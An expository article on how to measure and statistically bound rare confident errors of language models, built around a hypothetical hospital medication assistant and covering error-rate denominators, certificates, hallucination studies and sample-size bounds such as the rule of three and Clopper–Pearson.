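# Rare Confident Errors and the Statistics of Certifying AI for High-Stakes Use

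## Confident errors, failure rates and test evidence

A confident error is a false answer that an AI system gives without expressing doubt. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to produce a likely continuation of the text they receive. Organisations use them to answer questions in medicine, law, engineering and public administration. Most of the answers are right, but some are false and read exactly like the rest, so readers can't identify them from the text alone. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this "confabulation", though "hallucination" is the more common word. According to the guidance, the danger is that the confident tone leads people to believe false content and act on it. Its example is a false summary of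 a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

An occasional confident error does little damage in casual use, but a hospital, bank or regulator may want evidence that such errors are rare enough before an AI system goes into use. Gathering that evidence is largely a statistical problem, because testers see a finite number of answers and have to infer how often the system will fail on the many untested questions.

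### A hypothetical medication assistant

This example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. Hospital staff ask an AI assistant 1,000,000 medication questions a year, such as what the highest safe dose is for a patient with weak kidneys, or whether two drugs can share a drip line. The assistant answers 80% of the questions, or 800,000, without reservation. It refers the other 200,000, roughly 550 a day, to a pharmacist. Withholding an answer or passing the question to a person is called abstention.

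The hospital proposes a target of at most 1 false answer per 10,000 confident ones, which allows a long-run average of 80 a year. An assistant exactly at the target would give more than 80 false answers in some years and fewer in others. Testing cannot settle whether 80 is acceptable, which is a question about how institutions choose targets.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

"Confidence" can refer to the wording of an answer, a number attached to it, or a property of a statistical procedure.

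In the everyday sense, an answer is confident if it is worded assertively. "Give 5 mg twice daily" is confident, while "I think the usual dose is 5 mg, but check" is hedged. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) stress in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that people differ over how much doubt a word like "probably" conveys, which makes hedges hard to count. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), the main weakness of relying on what a model says about its own certainty is that the wording may reflect a style of communication picked up in training, and not how likely the answer is to be right. The medication assistant avoids the counting problem because no hedged answer reaches the staff, and any question that would need one goes to the pharmacist.

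A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that developers can obtain by asking the model to state a percentage, by reading the probabilities the model assigned to the pieces of text in its answer, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back. These methods can give different scores. The developer then sets a threshold, and the system releases only the answers that score above it. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct. Calibration alone does not make an answer safe to rely on. Even with perfect calibration, one in a hundred answers scored 0.99 is false, which is a hundred times the hospital's target.

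Testers can define a confident answer by its wording or by its confidence score. An answer worded without hedging may have a score of only 0.6, so testers need to choose one definition before they start counting confident errors.

A statistical confidence level describes how reliable the testing method is, not how sure the model is of its answers. Suppose testers draw a random sample of questions, count the false answers and calculate an upper bound, the largest failure rate still compatible with the results. If they work at a 95% confidence level and repeat the test many times with fresh samples, the real failure rate will be at or below the bound in at least 95% of the tests. NIST's *What are confidence intervals?* uses the same idea of repeated sampling to explain interval estimates in general. For the hospital, this means that an assistant whose real failure rate is worse than the target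 has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that 95% of the answers are right, or that any particular answer has a 95% chance of being right.

### Trials, the operational profile and the oracle

A trial is one use of the system under test. For the medication assistant, it is one question put to the complete system: the model, its instructions, its drug database and its release threshold. The trial ends in a correct confident answer, a false confident answer or a referral. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can have a different outcome on another run, and a trial is therefore specific to the run as well as the question.

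The failure rate is the probability that one such use ends in failure, given that the question comes from a stated population of uses. Software engineers use the term operational profile for the distribution of inputs that a system will meet in actual use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build the profile into their definition of the failure rate for programs that classify images. For a list of separate possible inputs, the definition comes to

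λ = Σ Op(x) · I(x)

where the sum runs over every possible input x, Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and I(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. (For a system that responds partly at random, I(x) becomes the probability of failure on x.)

The formula shows that the failure rate depends on both the system and the profile. Suppose 99% of the assistant's confident answers concern common drugs, and 1 in 50,000 of those is false. The other 1% concern rarely used drugs, and 1 in 100 of those is false. The overall rate is 0.99 × 0.00002 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 8,300, so the assistant misses its target. If rare drugs account for only 0.1% of the confident answers in testing, the same assistant shows a rate of about 1 in 33,000 and appears to pass comfortably.

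Most calculations with test results also assume that trials are independent, meaning that once the failure rate is fixed, the outcome of one trial gives no information about the outcome of the next. Dong and colleagues include this assumption in their definition. It lets statisticians treat a series of trials like repeated tosses of a very lopsided coin, and the usual formulas for how many trials a test needs depend on it. The assumption is easy to violate. Fifty rewordings of one question are not fifty independent trials, because a single mistake in the drug database can make all fifty answers wrong. The same thing happens in real use when an antibiotic runs short and two hundred nurses ask about the same substitute on the same morning.

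Finally, a test needs some way to decide whether each answer is false. The standard name for this is the oracle, according to *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the software-testing literature. It may be a reference answer, a program, a human expert or another language model. A short program can check a dose calculation, but to check an answer about whether a patient should stop a blood thinner before an operation, a pharmacist has to consult the guidelines and work the question out afresh. Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) states that for many systems "no cheap oracle exists", and a tester can confirm an answer only by repeating the system's task, by hand or through costly expert reading. Oracles also make mistakes, which matter a great deal when the failures they look for are as rare as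 1 in 10,000.

### Why average accuracy does not answer the question

Developers most often report accuracy, the share of test questions a system answers correctly. Accuracy is a reasonable measure of what a system can do but a poor guide to rare confident errors.

Accuracy can hide confident errors, partly because of how it scores abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a false answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure will then outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. At its target, the medication assistant gives 799,920 correct answers, 80 false ones and 200,000 referrals a year, for an accuracy of just under 80%. If the developer removes the option to refer, and the assistant gets 95% of the formerly referred questions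 right, accuracy rises to about 99%, but false answers rise from 80 to 10,080 a year.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and passes the matter to a person, testers should count that as successful and reliable behaviour. Accuracy scores count such abstentions as failures. The paper's approach seems right for the hospital, though referrals take pharmacists' time, and an assistant that referred everything would be useless.

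Averages also hide what kind of failures occurred. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy does not distinguish a system that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails equally often at random, or a harmless formatting slip from the deletion of someone's files. An assistant that always goes wrong on one drug is fairly easy to make safe, because the hospital can route questions about that drug to the pharmacist, but this does not work when errors are scattered at random. The average also counts a wrong tablet colour the same as a tenfold overdose.

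It can also be unclear which questions an accuracy figure covers. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the agency's work on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark (a standard test set) from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The hospital needs the wider figure for its own staff's questions. Even then, rounding can hide whether a system meets the hospital's limit. Error rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,500 both round to 100.0% accuracy at one decimal place, though the second is four times the limit.

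### Per question asked, or per confident answer

An error rate needs a denominator, and for a system that can abstain there are at least two sensible choices. The joint rate is the number of answers that are both confident and false, divided by all the questions asked. The conditional rate divides the same number by the confident answers only. The link between them is coverage, the fraction of questions that the system answers:

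joint rate = coverage × conditional rate

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) calculates coverage and the conditional rate from counts. With C correct answers and E errors among N questions, coverage is (C + E)/N and the conditional rate is E/(C + E). A system that always abstains has a joint rate of zero and no conditional rate, because C + E is zero. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) define the conditional rate as the expected number of errors among accepted answers divided by the expected number of acceptances. Testers try to estimate this underlying quantity from their counts.

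The error rates per question asked and per answer given are close at 80% coverage but far apart at low coverage. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model is wrong on 0.05% of the questions asked and the second on 8%, a 160-fold difference. Of the answers given, 1% and 10% are wrong, a tenfold difference.

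Either rate can improve without any improvement in the system. If the medication assistant referred a random half of its confident answers to the pharmacist, its false answers would fall from 80 to about 40 a year and the joint rate would halve, but the answers that staff still received would be no more trustworthy. If staff instead asked an extra 800,000 very easy questions a year and the assistant confidently answered them all correctly, the conditional rate would halve to 1 in 20,000, but the same 80 false answers would still reach the wards.

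Published figures sometimes use yet another denominator. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, report a "hallucination rate" that divides the false answers by all responses that were not fully correct, abstentions included. The same year of use at the hospital then yields three quite different numbers:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
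| Joint | 80 / 1,000,000 questions asked | 1 in 12,500 |
| Conditional | 80 / 800,000 confident answers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hallucination rate of Jackson and colleagues | 80 / 200,080 responses not fully correct | about 1 in 2,500 |

The hospital states its target as a conditional rate because a nurse with a confident answer on the screen needs to know how often such answers are false. A manager estimating yearly harm needs the joint rate and the number of questions. Anyone who publishes either rate should also give the coverage, so that readers can work out the other rate.

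### What a certificate must specify

A certificate here is a written statement that test evidence supports a claim about a failure rate. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a procedure for issuing one. A competent authority first fixes the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs that the certificate will cover. Testers then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than the acceptable probability. The order matters because a developer who had already seen the results could pick a target that the system happened to meet.

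A usable certificate has to specify the failure counted, the population of uses, the rate, the confidence level and the system version. For the medication assistant, it might read, "Version 1 of the assistant, with the September drug database, gives at most 1 false answer per 10,000 confident answers to medication questions from this hospital's staff, at a 95% confidence level."

Each part rules out a misreading. The hospital has to say whether an answer counts as false if it gives the right dose but leaves out a dangerous interaction. A result for adult wards is weak evidence about a children's hospital, where doses depend on body weight. The denominator must be stated, since 1 false answer per 10,000 questions asked would allow 100 a year instead of 80. Without a confidence level, the reader could not tell how strong the evidence was, because a developer could claim the same rate after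 five hundred trials or fifty thousand.

The version is probably the easiest part to overlook. Pan and colleagues require evidence from the exact configuration that will be used. When the model, its instructions, its tools or the surrounding workflow changes, they want the operator to document the change and retest whatever it affects. Levy and Perl likewise require a new certification after any material update or change in the range of inputs. A hospital that rents its model from an outside supplier therefore needs advance notice of every update, because a certificate for the old version does not cover the new one.

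## How often language models are confidently wrong

Releasing only answers that score above a threshold protects the hospital to the extent that false answers score lower than true ones. On average they do, and many error detectors rely on this. But experiments have found many false answers with high scores, including on questions that the same model can answer correctly when the wording changes.

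### False answers with high certainty

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty on questions it can otherwise answer correctly. They tested seven freely downloadable models, all small by current standards, on short factual questions from two public collections.

To test knowledge, they asked each model the same question several times and kept the questions it consistently got right. They then put those questions in a new setting. One version opened with a child asking for help with a school project. The other described two students, Alice and Bob, sitting a hard test, and contained small deliberate mistakes. Some models now gave wrong answers to questions they had just answered correctly. (The Alice and Bob text also states that guessing is better than leaving a blank, so it is more than a neutral rewording.)

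The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability the model gave to the first token, or piece of text, of its answer; the gap between that probability and that of the second most likely token; and semantic entropy. To calculate semantic entropy, they sampled several answers, grouped those that meant the same thing, and measured how widely the model spread its probability over the groups. Low entropy means the model keeps giving the same answer.

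For each measure of certainty, the researchers set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain. In one setting, about 20% of the errors of a basic Mistral model had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more. For the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about 20% of errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. This is a bad sign for practical use, because commercial assistants are also trained to follow instructions. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was as certain of its errors as one with 9 billion, or slightly more certain.

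The child and student settings produced these errors on the same questions more often than chance would explain. For a Llama model on one question collection, 27% of the questions with a highly certain error in either setting had one in both, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. A question that triggers such an error in the medication assistant may therefore trigger it for many members of staff.

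*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, checked whether the knowledge test detects knowledge. It sorted errors into those where the model consistently answered the plain question correctly and those where it consistently failed. The researchers then applied steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it produces an answer. Steering should help only if the model already contains the right answer. It cut errors made despite knowledge by up to 22% and improved the other group by less than 8%, which supports the sorting. The study again used a score threshold to measure certainty, and classed 9–43% of errors made despite knowledge as highly certain. Some methods for reducing errors did well on average but failed disproportionately on these highly certain errors.

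Both ranges are percentages of the model's errors, not of all its answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 1,000 questions and a change of setting makes it get 50 wrong. A range of 10–40% then means 5 to 20 highly certain errors, or 0.5–2% of the questions. The HACK study also counted any answer that differed from the reference as false, so correct, confidently given answers missing from the reference may have inflated its range.

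### Knowing both facts and still choosing wrongly

Larger commercial models make similar errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) paired scientists with very similar careers. For each pair, they wrote a short biography that fitted both scientists, then added one fact that ruled one of them out. One biography fits both Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten but ends by saying that the scientist never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether each man had won the prize. A model that answers both questions correctly but still picks Einstein has the facts it needs and fails to apply them.

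They put 2,925 such questions to four families of models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and without web search. They also recorded each model's stated confidence on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and setting | Errors, all questions | Errors when both facts known | Mean stated confidence when right | Mean stated confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 72 | 62 |
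| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 88 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 34.5% | 85 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 6.0% | 93 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 97 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 2.6% | 99 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 91 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.2% | 91 | 81 |

Lack of knowledge explains few of these errors. Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of them occurred on questions where the model got both facts right, and at most 5.5% on questions where it got both wrong. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rates warrant some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

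Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong association from training, such as between Einstein and great physics, outweighs the decisive fact. Their data rule out the simplest version of this idea, that models favor famous names, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. A more specific explanation is that particular links between people and awards or institutions cause the errors, but this is still a conjecture because the researchers could not inspect the training data.

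A second test used 500 questions about everyday choices, each containing the information needed to answer it. In one, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

The most encouraging result for the hospital is that models did better on the scientist test when the prompt included full profiles of both scientists. There were no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. An assistant that reads the relevant drug entry before answering should likewise do better than one that relies on memory. But even with the profiles, Claude at low effort got 5 of the 2,925 questions wrong, or about 1 in 600, which is above the hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000.

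### The limits of stated confidence and entropy

Most models in the table reported less confidence when they were wrong, so stated confidence carries some information about whether an answer is correct. The size of the drop varied widely. Gemini at low effort was 21 points less confident when it was wrong, while DeepSeek Chat was as confident in its errors as in its correct answers. Even a large drop in the average may not be enough for a hospital that releases answers above a confidence threshold, because the highest-scoring errors could still pass. If errors average 76, they could all score near 76, and a threshold of 95 would stop them. The same average could also come from a mixture of very low scores and scores of 99, and the threshold would let the errors scored at 99 through.

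Semantic entropy did worse on the scientist questions, where Hu and colleagues tested several error detectors on answers from a small Llama model. They reported AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.528, and 0.518 on questions where the model knew both facts. The other detectors based on uncertainty reached at most 0.580, and detectors that used the model's internal activations reached at most 0.657. A checker that compared each answer with the full profiles of both scientists scored 0.987, but it had information that the model lacked when it answered.

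Entropy measures how much a model's answers differ from one another, so it cannot detect a false answer that the model gives every time. It works better on guesses that change from one attempt to the next. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

### Why training produces false answers

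Kalai and colleagues trace guesses like these to pretraining, in which a model learns to match the statistics of a large body of text. They prove that the resulting "base model" must produce some falsehoods if it matches those statistics well, even when every sentence it learned from was true.

The proof turns the model into a classifier. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and the other half are plausible falsehoods, picked at random. The task is to label each statement valid or invalid. Any language model can take this quiz: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and invalid otherwise. The theorem states that

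generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

The generation error is the probability that the model produces a falsehood when it generates text. |V| is the number of valid statements, which is often tiny compared with |E|. For a person's birthday, for example, one date is correct and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the cutoff and the total the training distribution gives them. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by scaling those probabilities up or down.

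The inequality holds because every mistake in the quiz implies some false output. If the classifier accepts a falsehood, the model has given that falsehood a probability above the cutoff and will sometimes generate it. If the classifier rejects true statements, the model has given them very low probabilities. But a calibrated model must place the right total probability on statements below the cutoff. There are too few true statements to make up that total at such low probabilities, so most of it goes to falsehoods.

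Classification is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. Spelling has rules that a model can learn, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's log are species seen only once, the next sighting has about a one-in-five chance of being a new species. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts small corrections, which lower the guaranteed minimum to about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples.

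For the medication assistant, the closest equivalent to a birthday is perhaps a dose adjustment that appears in only one specialist leaflet. The comparison is loose because doses depend partly on pharmacology that a model can learn.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem leaves room for systems that never give false answers. Kalai and colleagues describe one that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem does not apply to this system because it is not calibrated to the training text, which contains far more than the system outputs. Any system that developers train further after pretraining, including the medication assistant, can also abstain.

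The theorem also does not show that false answers have high confidence scores. A calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday would give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. Its answer may sound certain, but the score would be low and a threshold would stop it. The theorem therefore explains errors of ignorance well, but does little to explain the highly certain errors that Simhi, Hu and their colleagues found on facts the models knew. These errors are more dangerous for the hospital because they can pass the threshold.

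Kalai and colleagues also argue that models keep guessing after further training because tests give an abstention no more credit than a false answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer containing falsehoods.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the test instructions and charge t/(1 − t) points for each false answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

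p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a false answer costs 9 points. The hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to t = 0.9999 and a cost of 9,999 points, so one false answer would cancel 9,999 correct ones. This corrects the incentive, but a model can follow the instruction only as well as it can judge its own chance of being right. Web search does not remove the problem either. When a search finds nothing useful, ordinary grading still rewards a guess.

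### Error rates of late-2026 models

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* is Artificial Analysis' current version of the factual-knowledge test by Jackson and colleagues. It covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. It has 3,000 open-answer questions, and each model is run on it once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Jackson and colleagues generated the questions in the original, larger set with a language model, using academic and industry sources.

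Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions falsely. The remaining 9% or so were partial answers and abstentions. From these rounded figures, the error rate is about

- 12% of all questions asked (the joint rate);
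- 13% of the answers that were either right or wrong (the conditional rate);
- 57% of the responses that were not fully correct (the benchmark's "hallucination rate").

The lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, which is far below 57%. When Gemini didn't have a correct answer, it almost always abstained or gave a partial one. The rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so Gemini's joint rate must be below 4%. But a low hallucination rate isn't evidence that a model knows a lot, because a model can also get one by abstaining often. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate.

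The leading models have improved quickly. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. Claude Fable 5.2 now gives more than six correct answers for every false one, on a harder set of questions.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's September launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test, then 2%, then 4.2% again. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, software and test run. Researchers at Stanford pointed out that the model's technical documentation did not give the number of test items. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether 4.2% and 2% differ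 by two false answers or two hundred. If results can change by even one percentage point between runs, that change is a hundred times the hospital's limit.

### Why a rate on hard questions is not a deployment rate

These percentages don't estimate how often an assistant will be wrong at work, because the testers chose questions that models tend to get wrong. Hu and colleagues kept only the 0.01% of scientist pairs that were most similar, and state that their test does not measure how common such errors are in real use. Simhi and colleagues chose settings that led models to make mistakes. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and notes that this lowered most models' scores although the models had not changed.

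Hard questions are useful for comparing models, since a test that every model passes can't show which is better. But an estimate of the failure rate in use has to be based on the operational profile. Most of the hospital's questions are probably routine, and the assistant can consult a drug database, so its error rate should be far below 13%. However, staff write in a hurry, using abbreviations and leaving out details that a benchmark question would include, which could raise the error rate.

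Even a few hard questions can push the assistant's error rate above the hospital's target. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of its confident answers is to a question as hard for it as the benchmark's questions are for Claude Fable 5.2, that 13% of those answers are false, and that all its other confident answers are correct. Its overall error rate is then 0.001 × 0.13, or about 1 in 7,700, which is too high. The hospital has to find the actual share of hard questions by sampling what its own staff ask, because a benchmark cannot measure it.

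## How many trials bound a failure rate

Once the hospital can sample at random from the questions its staff ask, it has to decide how many to test. The number depends mainly on the failure rate it wants to rule out and on how many false answers it will allow, and it is smallest when the hospital allows none.

### A test with no false answers

A run of correct answers does not prove that a system never fails, because a system that fails occasionally also produces long runs of correct answers. Suppose each confident answer is false with probability p, independently of the others. Each is then correct with probability 1 − p, and the chance that n in a row are all correct is (1 − p)^n. At a 95% confidence level, the hospital wants an assistant exactly at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

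(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.0001 the right-hand side is 29,955.8, so the test needs 29,956 confident answers, all of them correct. An assistant with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance of passing.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a finished test. After n correct answers and no false ones, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When failures are rare, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the test needs about 3/p trials, and the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), and credited it to the Canadian statistician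 Hanley. They state the rule for series of more than 30 operations.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without failure, 95% confidence | Trials without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Reducing the upper bound on the failure rate to a tenth requires ten times as many trials, while raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

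The medication assistant answers 80% of questions, so the hospital needs about 37,445 questions to get 29,956 confident answers. The share of referrals will vary, so testers should fix the number of confident answers and keep drawing questions until they reach it. At five minutes per answer, a pharmacist would need about 2,500 hours to check them all. Testing against a limit of 1 in a million would take almost four years of the hospital's confident answers, unless testers sampled in a way that made failures more common.

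Most published tests are far smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used sets of safety questions, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on all 2,100, its harm rate could still be 1 in 701. For a set of 520 prompts, the bound is 1 in 174. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 95% of the time, so a clean result is hardly evidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Seven of the eight sets are big enough to establish a limit of 1 in 100.

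*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports such a bound for a system that turns plain-language descriptions into formal engineering models. All 604 test cases eventually passed an automatic check, and the paper puts the failure rate below about 0.5% for cases drawn from the same mixture.

The number of trials needed depends on whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided. The hospital only wants to know how high the failure rate could be, so it can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side. A two-sided interval splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. With only 2.5% for the upper limit, the hospital would need 36,887 correct answers instead of 29,956. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies a two-sided interval to harmful replies.

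### Allowing for some failures

If the 29,956 answers include one false one, the assistant does not pass, but the result still gives a bound. The standard method is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For k failures in n trials, the upper bound U is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, j) · U^j · (1 − U)^(n − j) = 0.05, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n trials fail. With k = 0, this reduces to the formula for a clean test. For rare failures, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer and is easier to work with. If μ = nU is the expected number of failures, the equation becomes

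e^(−μ) · (1 + μ + μ²/2 + … + μ^k/k!) = 0.05

The solutions are about 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one and 6.30 for two. One false answer in 29,956 therefore gives an upper bound of 4.74/29,956, or about 1 in 6,300. To show a rate below p, the hospital needs about 4.74/p trials if it allows one failure and 6.30/p if it allows two.

The extra trials make the test fairer to good systems. The 95% confidence level limits the chance that a bad assistant passes, but it doesn't ensure that a good one will. An assistant that gives 1 false answer in 20,000 has half the failure rate the hospital allows, yet its chance of giving 29,956 answers without an error is (1 − 0.00005)^29,956, or about 22%. At a tenth of the allowed rate, the chance is still only 74%. To have a 95% chance of passing, the assistant would need a failure rate of about 1 in 584,000.

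| False answers allowed | Confident answers needed | Questions needed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 37,445 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | about 59,300 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | about 78,700 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | about 194,400 | about 243,000 | 82% | over 99% |

Under every plan in the table, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. A hospital that expects a very good system can choose the second or third plan and avoid most unlucky rejections. If the system is only twice as good as required, a reliable decision takes roughly a quarter of the questions asked in a year. Failing the zero-failure test is therefore weak evidence that a system misses the target.

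Comparing the failure rates of two versions takes even more trials. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. By the same calculation, detecting a drop from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 takes about 371,000 confident answers from each version.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs 150 million trials

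Researchers who want a guarantee without assuming much about their data often use Hoeffding's inequality. It applies to the average of any independent scores between 0 and 1. If p is the true rate and p̂ the rate in the test, then the chance that p exceeds p̂ by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(20) / (2ε²)

With a margin ε of 1 in 10,000, the inequality requires n to be about 150 million trials, or 187 years of the hospital's confident answers. For a test of 29,956 trials with no failures, it guarantees only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 141.

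Hoeffding's inequality is correct, but it has to cover the worst case, in which scores are 0 or 1 with equal probability and have a variance of 0.25. A failure with probability 1 in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001, which is 2,500 times smaller, so the observed rate is usually much closer to the true one. The inequality does not account for this difference. Its margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whereas the zero-failure bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

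Some bounds use the sample variance instead, but a clean test has a sample variance of zero. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning under safety limits, proves that a valid bound of this kind must keep some margin even then, because a process that rarely fails can produce the same clean sample as one that never fails. The proof uses 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the zero-failure bound with δ in place of 0.05.

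### Why ordinary error bars fail near zero

Error bars for language-model tests usually rest on a normal approximation, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for tests with many questions. The tester takes the observed accuracy s, calculates the standard error √(s(1 − s)/n), and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. This range, often called the Wald interval, has no width if the answers are all correct or all wrong, because s(1 − s) is then zero. *LatentMD* (2026), a test of formatting errors in generated text, gives the example of a 100% failure rate in 180 attempts. The Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary passes and failures to the data, runs from 97.9% to 100%.

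The approximation also does badly in less extreme cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, likewise found that Wald intervals and the basic bootstrap, which resamples the test data, were the least accurate of the methods compared. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that in simulated pass-or-fail tests with 15 to 100 items, average coverage was 95.3% for Wilson intervals, 83.7% for a standard t-interval and 82.5% for the bootstrap.

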